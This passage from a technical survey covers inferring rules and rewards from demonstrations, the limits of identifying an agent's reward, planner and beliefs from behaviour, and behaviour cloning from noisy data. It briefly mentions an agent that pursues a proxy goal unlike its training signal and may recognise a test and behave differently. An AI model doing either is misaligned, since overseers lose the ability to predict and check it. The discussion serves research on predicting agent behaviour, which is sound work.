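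This shows that a learned rule can be added to a known one without tuning. It does not compare combined rules with combined rewards, although the difficulty of combining rewards was a large part of the motivation. The example in which an inferred reward sent the robot through lava changed the map rather than adding two rewards.

Another limitation of the 2018 formula is that it is valid only if actions have deterministic effects or the agent cannot react to what happens. In a windy grid, it would overstate the agent's chance of good luck and leave out its ability to correct its course after slipping. To remove this limitation, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use maximum causal entropy, which handles chance correctly. A naive version would take time exponential in the length of an episode, but they store the possible histories in a compact diagram whose size grows only linearly with that length.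 Their approach can even infer a task that the agent failed to complete, for example when it keeps steering towards a yellow tile and away from red ones but the wind pushes it off course.

### Building rules from templates

Calculating *q* also requires a model of the environment. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that doesn't need one. The learner receives only the truth values of a list of propositions at each step, and the method assumes that every demonstration is acceptable. A candidate rule can contain three types of clause: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be completed, or one subtask must come before another.

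A demonstration that satisfies a rule with *N* clauses contributes a score of 2*ᴺ*, so each extra clause doubles the score. This is equivalent to assuming that random behaviour would satisfy each clause half the time. Shah and colleagues set the penalty for breaking the rule so that one violation would cancel the evidence from four compliant demonstrations. They also tried a score that ignored the number of clauses, but it tended to favour simple rules that contained little information about the task.

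There are too many combinations of clauses to check them all, so the program draws 10,000 samples with a Markov chain, a random search that spends more time on more probable rules. It returns a list of rules with their probabilities. In one simulated task, an agent had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order. With at least ten demonstrations, the program ranked the true rule among the five most probable. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

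The second test used 71 recordings of people setting a dinner table. They had to place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, and keep their wrists away from a centrepiece. With one set of assumptions about the order of subtasks, the program identified the correct rule. With another, which favoured longer sequences, it added a requirement to place the fork before the spoon. The instructions didn't include this requirement, but people placed the fork first in 67 of the 71 recordings. A method that tolerates occasional errors can easily mistake a common habit for a rule with a few violations.

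*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that can also learn from examples of unacceptable behaviour. Those examples could reveal that the order of the cutlery doesn't matter, if someone included recordings in which only the order varied. The researchers applied this version to simulated air-combat exercises, where a mission commander had judged whether each mission met its objectives. They report that its predictions agreed well with the commander's judgements.

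### Searching by violation cost

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) measures how badly a trajectory violates a rule. The violation cost is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. Under the rule "never enter red", crossing one red tile has a violation cost of at most 1, while spending the whole episode on red has a much higher one. A rule explains the behaviour well if the demonstrator violates it much less than a random agent does. The learner needs a full model of the environment. A genetic algorithm searches for short formulas that explain the behaviour well, recombining and altering a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations.

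The first test shows why recorded actions can matter. The environment has a good state and a bad one. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and the other action never does. An agent following the rule "always be in the good state" chose "try" at every step of three ten-step demonstrations, but reached the good state only once. The learner favoured a rule impossible to satisfy in 18 of 20 runs when it evaluated rules by the states the agent had reached, but found the correct rule in all 20 runs when it used the expected results of the agent's actions.

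In the second test, a cleaning robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. No run returned this rule, but all of them returned "the room is always clean" and "the room will eventually be clean". Both are shorter than the true rule, but only the second explains the demonstrations better, as measured by violation cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz say these are arguably better descriptions, since they lead to the same behaviour. The action-based version took about nine hours on average, even though the environment had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz also acknowledge that ordinary reward functions could express the tasks in both tests, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have found those functions faster.

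### Learning automata

An automaton, a set of memory states connected by arrows, can also represent a rule. Each observation moves the automaton along an arrow, and a trajectory complies if it ends in a state marked as accepting. An automaton for the drying rule would need states that record whether the robot is wet. Automata are useful when nobody knows in advance how much of the past matters, but there are infinitely many of them, so the learner cannot list every candidate.

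*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) infers a task from demonstrations. In one example, a robot must avoid lava and reach a charger. It slips into water and then detours to a drying tile, which would be surprising if the task were only to reach the charger. The algorithm looks for an imagined trajectory that, if labelled as allowed or forbidden, would make the real one less surprising. Here, it might provisionally label going straight from the water to the charger as forbidden. It then finds a small automaton consistent with all the provisional labels so far, and repeats the process. The researchers report that this can identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

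Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, developed a simpler method for robots that assemble things:

1. Group similar configurations that occur often in the demonstrations, such as "the red block is here", and treat each group as a sub-goal.
2. Rewrite each demonstration as the order in which it achieved the sub-goals.
3. Create one memory state for each set of completed sub-goals, and add an arrow for every step that someone demonstrated.
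4. Give each arrow a probability based on how often the demonstrators chose it.

From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the method recovered all six valid orders, meaning those that place each lower block before the one above it. A robot arm started with the demonstrators' favourite order. When the camera could not find the yellow block, the robot switched to another valid order and continued. An automaton of this type could also record that people usually place the fork before the spoon, without requiring that order.

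The method was much faster than two earlier ones. One, which used a general-purpose logic solver, ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals. The other failed to infer correct rules even for simple tasks. To achieve this speed, Baert and colleagues let each sub-goal occur only once and record which sub-goals are complete, but not the order in which the robot achieved them. This works for stacking blocks, but not for a robot that may get wet several times and must dry off each time.

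### Learning a penalty and switching between policies

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) present a method that learns something between a rule and a reward. The agent must maximise a known reward while respecting a constraint that it can learn only from examples. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player gets 10 points for each dot and can earn 200 for eating a ghost while the ghosts are temporarily "scared". The constraint was not to eat ghosts.

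The 100 demonstrations came from a program that was trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten and that chose a random action 3% of the time to imitate human error. From these demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning inferred a weight of −0.97 for eating a ghost, compared with +0.28 from demonstrations of ordinary high-scoring play. A policy trained on the inferred reward averaged 1,269 points and ate a ghost about once every 33 games, while a policy trained on the game's own score averaged 1,676 points.

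A third program, the orchestrator, decides at each step which policy controls the game, based only on the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It learns from a weighted average of the game's reward and the inferred reward, where λ is the weight on the inferred reward. With moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the high-scoring policy until the ghosts became scared, then switch to the cautious one until they recovered. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, even if neither policy is easy to understand.

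However, a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. Noothigattu and colleagues could find this threshold because they knew the constraint and could count the violations. An engineer with only the demonstrations would have to choose λ some other way.

### What the demonstrator gave up

Noothigattu and colleagues infer the constraint without using the game's score, although they know it. Constraint inference, by contrast, assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing a known reward, and looks for places where they could have obtained more of it but did not. A rule forbidding the higher-reward behaviour would explain why they avoided it.

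Suppose the observer knows the rewards for reaching the goal and for moving on the three-by-three grid. The straight path would earn 8, but the agent takes the detour and earns 6. If the agent is competent, something must have ruled out the straight path, and the red tile is the only tile on that path that the detour avoids.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025) combine this idea with temporal logic in *ILCL*, short for inverse logic-constraint learning. They look for a rule that the demonstrator always obeys and that minimises

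(the most reward any policy can earn under the rule) − (the reward the demonstrator earns).

With no rule, the difference on the grid is 8 − 6 = 2. Forbidding the red tile reduces it to 0. Forbidding the top row leaves it at 2, so this standard does not support that rule, although the comparison with random behaviour would favour it. But forbidding both the tile and the row also gives 0, so the observer still needs a preference for simpler rules.

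Solving this directly would mean training a new policy for every candidate rule. Cho and colleagues instead alternate between two steps:

1. Find a rule that every demonstration obeys and that the policies trained so far break as often as possible.
2. Train a new policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying this rule, and return to step 1.

After several rounds, they keep the rule whose policy acts most like the demonstrator. A genetic algorithm carries out the first step. It needs no templates and chooses numerical thresholds, such as a safe distance. In one navigation task, the true rule required the agent to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times, and more than 0.25 units from blue areas until it had come within 0.08 units of a green area. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm learned thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. However, the learned rule wrongly lifted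 the red restriction along with the blue one once the agent had reached a green area.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks, a surface-wiping task, and a task that involved inserting a peg into a shallow hole. They also used the learned rules to train new policies in new environments. The five rival methods inferred either rewards or constraints without temporal logic. In the new environments, they broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of trajectories. The only exception was on the wiping task, where one method broke the rule less often but often got stuck at the start.

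The new method had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the true rule in 63.3% of the peg-insertion trajectories. Most of these violations were small. Some occurred because the training in step 2 treats the rule as a penalty, so the policy can break it to gain reward. To separate this problem from errors in the learned rules, Cho and colleagues took one learned rule for each task and examined only trajectories that obeyed it. On average, 7.8% of these broke the true rule. The highest rate was 18.5%, for a task in which the agent had to visit red, green and blue areas in that order. For these examples, the learned rules were much more accurate than the policies' violation rates suggest.

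A learned rule also worked on a real robot arm. The training holes were tilted by at most 10 degrees, but after up to four hours of further practice at each new angle, the robot inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees.

### Missing vocabulary and untested rules

All these methods require someone to choose the terms in which a rule can be written. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supplied the four tile colours, and Shah and colleagues assumed that every relevant proposition was known. Baert and colleagues find the sub-goals automatically, but first have to specify which groups of features could define one. Cho and colleagues gave every method they tested the features that appear in the true rule. If a demonstrator avoids certain tiles because they are hot, and the learner can only represent colours, it may infer a rule about a colour that happens to match the hot tiles, which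 will fail if the tiles are repainted.

A larger vocabulary reduces this risk but makes the search harder. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With more candidates, more rules also fit a small set of demonstrations by coincidence.

Even with the right vocabulary, demonstrations provide no evidence about a rule if they take place where it cannot be broken. If a grid contains no water, every possible trajectory satisfies the drying rule. The probability *q* is then 1, so the score (1/*q*)*ⁿ* is also 1, however many demonstrations the learner has.

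Other methods fill this gap with their own assumptions. Shah and colleagues' score doubles for every clause that a demonstration satisfies, even if nothing in the demonstration could have led the agent to break it. Their program also starts by giving each "always" clause an 80% chance of being part of the rule. After ten demonstrations that never come near a certain hazard, the odds that avoiding it is part of the rule are therefore 4 × 2¹⁰, or about 4,000 to 1. In their simulated tests, they moved the hazards at random between demonstrations, so each hazard had a chance to get in the agent's way. Baert and colleagues' automaton treats any undemonstrated step as invalid, because it has no arrow for it.

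More demonstrations of the same kind cannot correct these assumptions. The observer has to see the agent in a situation where obeying the rule would leave it worse off. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could construct such situations itself and ask the demonstrator what to do in them.

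## What observed behaviour cannot settle

An observer who can put the agent in new situations learns more than one who can only watch, but some questions may remain unanswered however long the observation lasts. An unknown is identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it to one answer. An agent's reward may not be identifiable because several rewards make the same behaviour optimal, or because the observer does not know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Even an observer who knows the reward and how the agent turns it into actions may be unable to predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment, because its past behaviour need not reveal what it believes about that environment.

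### Different rewards, same behaviour

On the three-by-three grid, a flawless agent's detour shows only that its penalty for entering red is above 2, because such an agent takes a detour only if the penalty exceeds the number of extra moves. Moving the walls changes the length of the detour, which narrows the range. If the agent accepts four extra moves but not six, its penalty is between 4 and 6.

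*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) develops this idea into a general method. The rewards that make an observed policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and each new environment adds more inequalities. With suitable environments, the only rewards left are the true one and versions of it in which every state's reward is increased or decreased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Amin and Singh treat these as equivalent. Adding the same number to every state doesn't change which policies are optimal here because their agents never stop acting. They also have to exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, since it fits any behaviour.

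If the experimenter can choose the effect of every action, the method runs as follows:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let one action keep the agent where it is and another take it to the partner state, so that its choice shows which state it prefers. Repeat with the winners until one state remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for ever and a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
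3. Adjust α, halving the range each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and an error of at most 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough.

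Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one tile is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged some tile by more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. In one example, an agent always heads for the same tile, and only changing the walls reveals that a second tile also attracts it.

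A noisily rational agent reveals more, but a single environment is still not enough. On a grid of nine tiles with four moves, the observer has to find 36 rewards, one for each move from each tile. The policy supplies only 27 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each tile must add up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show what the nine missing numbers are. The observer can assign any value *v*(*s*) to each state, and exactly one reward will then explain the policy:

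*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (the average of *v* over the possible next states).

Here γ is the discount factor and λ measures how noisy the agent is. The observer cannot tell how much the agent chose a move for its immediate reward and how much for the state it led to, and potential-based shaping relies on this ambiguity.

Suppose the observer also sees an agent with the same reward act in a second environment or with a different discount factor. The two policies must come from the same *f*, which gives 36 equations for the 18 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ enough. If they barely differ, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

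### When the ambiguity matters

An observer does not always need to identify the reward exactly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose that data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer for that purpose.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a noisily rational agent in an unchanged environment, all the rewards that fit the complete policy rank every possible policy in the same order. A new agent trained on any of them would therefore learn the right behaviour. This guarantee requires the demonstrator to be noisy in exactly the way the observer assumes.

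Rewards that fit a flawless agent all make the same policy best, but they can rank the other policies differently. On the grid, the detour is best whether the penalty for crossing red is 3 or 1,000. With a penalty of 3, crossing red earns 5, while an eight-move trip that avoids red earns only 2. With a penalty of 1,000, crossing is far worse than that trip. This matters in practice because reinforcement learning often produces a policy that falls short of the best.

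A reward learned from behaviour can lose all its guarantees when the environment changes. Suppose a move leads to place A or place B with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 100 for A and −100 for B, so the agent's behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the move later always leads to A, it earns 0 under the first reward and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of an action have changed, the average learned reward for that action could be any number. This result applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action.

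Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each contains information the other lacks. But most kinds of data they examined leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so they too suggest observing the agent in several environments.

### When the planner is unknown

These results all assume that the observer knows the agent's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *p* is the planner and *R* is the reward. A pair is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that the planner produces this policy when given this reward.

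For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that produces π from that reward. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. An agent that takes a detour around red tiles might therefore have a reward that favours stepping on them, but a planner that always steers it away.

Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because a complete record of what it does in every environment is a larger policy, and the same proof applies to it. If the observer picks a reward compatible with the behaviour and maximises it on the agent's behalf, the loss could be at least half of the worst possible loss.

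A common response to such results is to prefer simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity would exclude the absurd ones. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and consider three "degenerate" pairs:

| Planner | Reward | Explanation of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns π | 0 everywhere | The agent wants nothing and takes the detour anyway |
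| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other | The agent wants to make each of these moves for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other | The agent dislikes these moves and always does what it dislikes most |

All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is not much more complex than the policy.

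Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so does a second pair, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs again before it plans. The second pair's program is only slightly longer. A learner that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that a person wants the opposite of what they really want.

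One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined precisely. They do show, however, that counting running time as well as length would still not identify the correct explanation.

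They also conjecture, without proving it, that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time, so describing someone's rationality involves choices that their behaviour does not determine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity does not depend on it, because the problem of opposite rewards would remain even if the sensible account were very short.

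### How assumed rationality changes the answer

The problem arises even with a much narrower choice of planners. Take the noisy agent that makes the detour 9 times in 10, and let β be its assumed sensitivity to reward. The earlier estimate of 4.2 for the red penalty used β = 1. In general, β(*x* − 2) must equal ln 9, so the inferred penalty is

*x* = 2 + 2.2/β.

The table shows the penalty for several values of β, and how often each version of the agent would take the detour if the builder lengthened it from two extra moves to four.

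| Assumed β | Inferred penalty for red | Predicted share of trips that take the longer detour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 77% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 14% |
| −1 | −0.2 | 99% |

All four versions fit the original behaviour perfectly. The agent in the last row is anti-rational and tends to choose the worse option. Its negative penalty makes red slightly attractive, which makes the detour the worse option, so the agent usually takes it. Lengthening the detour makes it worse still, so the agent chooses it even more often.

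In this case, watching the agent with the longer detour would resolve the ambiguity, but only because the observer already knows that each move has a reward of −1. Without that knowledge, doubling β and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would reversing the signs of β and every reward. The observer also needs to know that the agent's mistakes follow the exponential formula. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people who compare pairs of trajectories. If people's mistakes follow this formula, the observer can infer from the error rate how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas flawless comparisons show only which is better. With a different type of noise, this extra information may be missing or misleading.

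People also make systematic mistakes, which noise does not describe well. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019; not the Shah group that inferred rules from templates) give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A sensible observer would conclude that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumed that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

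A bias can help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who must decide whether to pass a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

### Can assumptions or data supply the planner?

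People often agree about what others want and where they have made mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include standards for what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption might be that people who repeatedly work towards something usually want it. A few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient, but the 2018 paper does not establish which ones.

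Evidence from inside the agent may help separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She would call if she wanted to win money and believed, from the probabilities of the cards, that she had the better hand. She would also call if she wanted to flatter Bob by losing and believed, from his confident manner, that his hand was better. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code and see whether it calculates card probabilities or studies Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for code with helpful labels.

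Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that receives a map and a reward and predicts the demonstrator's policy. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, which is questionable for people, who may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. This assumption still leaves the problem of opposite rewards, so they tried two ways to remove it:

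- *Known rewards for some tasks.* The network learns the planner from these tasks. The program then holds the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks.
- *A demonstrator who is close to optimal.* The program learns the planner and the rewards together, but favours planners that come close to optimal behaviour.

The demonstrators were programs with deliberate biases. Some overestimated the chance that a move would go as planned, while others looked only a few steps ahead and missed larger rewards further away. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned so inaccurately that this gain was far smaller than the loss from not using an exact planning algorithm, even when the learner was given the rewards for some tasks. Better networks might reduce the loss, but the method would still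 need one of the two extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise that combines data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human planning will ever be fully accurate, so they ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. To compare two rewards, they remove differences due to shaping and scale, then measure the distance between what remains. They prove that this distance is small exactly when following one reward instead of the other can do little harm in that environment. They also cite experiments with models from behavioural psychology, in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward but more accurate models reduced them. An imperfect correction for bias may therefore still be useful, although a small error in the model might cause a large error in the reward.

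### Does it help to know how the agent was trained?

The developers of an artificial agent know which reward and algorithm they used to train it, and this knowledge is strong evidence about the planner. If training has steadily raised the agent's reward, the theory that it is trying to minimise that reward is not credible. The developers can also compare the agent's behaviour with a known reward in many tasks, as Shah and colleagues' method requires.

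Training shows much less about what the agent would pursue in situations it has not met. If the goal is always in the bottom right corner during training, an agent that seeks the goal and one that seeks the corner earn the same reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that may have adopted such a proxy, a target that correlates with its training signal but differs from it. They conclude that nobody can infer what the agent will do in a new environment without some assumption about how closely the proxy and the training signal are related. Knowing how the agent was trained therefore helps us understand its planner, but does not by itself identify its reward.

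### Predicting actions in a new environment

Most of Bellot and colleagues' analysis concerns a simpler case, in which the observer can see exactly what the agent is trying to maximise. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, which predicts the effects of its own actions and of outside interventions.
- It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to this model, where utility lies between 0 and 1.
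- Its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent "grounded".
- The observer knows these effects too, because the agent has tried every action often enough.

These assumptions favour the observer, but they may not be enough to predict even one choice. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. The developers want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level.

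Suppose patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training, and which would work with the drug according to two possible world models.

| Type | Has this blood pressure naturally? | Works in training | Works with the drug, model A | Works with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
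| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Both models predict the training results perfectly. With the drug, model A predicts that treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. Model B predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An agent with model A would therefore choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0, but an observer could not distinguish the two agents by their past behaviour.

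The observer can still calculate some limits. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already have this blood pressure, so treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Training provides no evidence about the other 60%, so either treatment might work for all or none of them. The success rate is therefore between 40% and 100% for treatment 1 and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0, which puts the advantage of treatment 1 between −0.4 and 0.8.

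An observer can rule out an action only if some other action is better in every world model that fits the data. Here, that means the worst case for one treatment must beat the best case for the other. Let *m* be the share of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure in training, and let *a* and *b* be the success rates of the two treatments among those patients. The observer can rule out the treatment with success rate *b* if

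*ma* > *mb* + (1 − *m*).

This is a simplified form of Bellot and colleagues' condition, for the case where the observer knows nothing else about the patient and the treatment does not affect blood pressure. They prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every alternative, some world model that fits the data makes the action in question at least as good as the others. If *m* is one half or less, the condition cannot hold, whatever the success rates. With the success rates in the example, it holds only if *m* exceeds two thirds.

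Bellot and colleagues repeat the calculation under other assumptions. The table shows the smallest advantage that each treatment could have over the other. A figure above 0 would let the observer rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the agent's beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
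| The same, but its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| No drug, but 90% of the new patients have this blood pressure for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the agent pursues a proxy that is met at least 90% of the time when the treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1.00 | −1.00 |

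The figures in the third row are cautious limits, so the true range may be narrower. In the fourth row, knowing how the agent was trained helps because a known link between the training signal and the proxy keeps the limits informative. Without that link, both limits would fall to −1. In the last row, past behaviour provides no information.

Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range. So can knowledge of cause and effect, such as evidence that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery once the observer accounts for some recorded factor. Amin and Singh's result may seem more optimistic because it assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new maze, which requires the agent to know how each maze works. The observer then has only the reward to infer from its choices. Bellot and colleagues' observer has to predict the agent's choice in a new environment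 before seeing it, and the agent may have mistaken beliefs about that environment. Testing the agent there would show what it chooses, but the test may be unsafe, or the agent may recognise it and behave differently.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can show that an agent believes its decisions are fair. Under their counterfactual definition, a decision is fair to a person if the expected outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. The fairness gap is the difference between these two expected outcomes according to the agent's model.

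If a decision has an average utility of 0.7 for people in one group, the gap for these people could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so an observer can never prove from behaviour that the agent believes a decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is even close to fair. An observer can still measure whether two groups receive different decisions or outcomes, but no record of how people were treated can show what the agent believes would have happened to the same people in a different group.

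Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harmful to a person who would have been better off with a default decision. Among the patients in the medical example who do not naturally have the relevant blood pressure, each treatment works for one in three. Switching from treatment 0 to treatment 1 harms nobody if the same patients would recover with either treatment, and harms a third of the group if different patients would recover with each. The success rates limit the expected harm to between zero and one third. A grounded agent's belief about the expected harm must lie within this range, but its behaviour does not show where.

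## Noisy demonstrations, unskilled demonstrators and misleading cues

Most guarantees for behaviour cloning concern how closely the clone matches the demonstrator, so they are of little use if the demonstrator performs badly. People who teach robots press the wrong button, overshoot the target or lose concentration, and large datasets combine demonstrations from people with very different levels of skill. The damage depends on both the number of errors and whether they are all in the same direction.

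### What a clone learns from imperfect data

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, model a demonstrator who usually follows the right policy π\* but follows some other policy with probability ε. The actions recorded in a state then come from a mixture:

π_D(*a* | *s*) = (1 − ε) × π\*(*a* | *s*) + ε × π_err(*a* | *s*).

With enough data, a flexible clone trained on the log loss reproduces this mixture, including the errors. If it samples actions from the learned probabilities, it will make errors about as often as the demonstrator did. It can do better by always taking the most probable action, as long as that action is still the right one.

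- *Random slips.* Suppose there are four possible moves, and a slip picks one of the four at random. The right move then has probability 1 − 3ε/4, and each of the others has ε/4. With ε = 0.4, that is 70% against 10%. The right move stays ahead for any ε below 1, so the clone can outperform the person it learned from.
- *Systematic errors.* If every error is the same wrong move, the right move has probability 1 − ε and the wrong one has ε. The clone's choice flips once ε exceeds one half, and more data only makes it more certain of the wrong answer. This threshold applies to each state separately. Someone who errs on 5% of steps overall may still take the wrong turn at one junction most of the time.
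- *Mixed skill.* With several demonstrators, the clone learns an average of their policies, weighted by how many of the steps recorded in that state came from each. A novice who takes twice as long as an expert supplies two thirds of the steps, even if both give the same number of demonstrations. In awkward states that experts never get into, all the examples come from novices.
- *Two valid actions.* Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, with a steering angle of −1, and half pass on the right, with +1. Nobody has made an error, but a clone that outputs one angle and minimises the squared error learns the average, which is 0, and drives into the obstacle. A clone that chooses between "left" and "right" as separate options gives each 50%, and either will do.

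The last problem comes from the form of the policy, so a more flexible policy can solve it. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, which lets it represent several separate peaks. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that had to push two blocks into two target zones and could do so in several ways. An ordinary clone succeeded 34.4% of the time and a diffusion policy 83.6%, although the two networks also differed in other respects.

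Averaging cancels continuous errors that scatter evenly around the right value, but not errors with a constant offset. If 20% of the recorded angles are 0.4 too high, the average is 0.08 too high however much data the clone has. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, measured the difference on a simulated arm that picks up an object. They corrupted 20% of the recorded states and 20% of the actions. A clone succeeded 44% of the time when the noise was bell-shaped and centred on zero, and 9% of the time when they added an offset of 0.4 to each error.

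### When noise helps

When a demonstrator makes a mistake and the robot carries it out, the robot goes off course, and the next few recorded steps show the demonstrator bringing it back. The mistake adds one bad label to the data and perhaps several good ones. Engineers sometimes add noise on purpose because examples of recovery limit compounding error.

Noise added to a recording doesn't give the learner examples of recovering from mistakes, as noise in the demonstrator's actions can. Sasaki and Yamashina's simulated demonstrators slip while performing the task, so their data include recoveries. Chen and colleagues add noise after the demonstration, as a faulty sensor might, so the robot never leaves its course and has nothing to recover from. Results from the two kinds of test are therefore hard to compare.

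Yang and colleagues want to use imperfect demonstrations because they are cheaper to collect than expert ones and cover more situations.

### Reweighting by the clone's own agreement

Sasaki and Yamashina handle noisy demonstrations without any information beyond the demonstrations themselves. They train a clone, weight each recorded action by the probability the clone gives it, train a new clone on the weighted data, and repeat. Unusual actions get low weights and gradually have less and less influence on the clone.

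When the choice is between separate actions, the first clone gives each action a probability equal to its share of the data, *p*. Training the second clone weights that action by *p*, so its probability becomes proportional to *p*². In the third round it is proportional to *p*³, and so on. The table shows the probability of the right action in one state.
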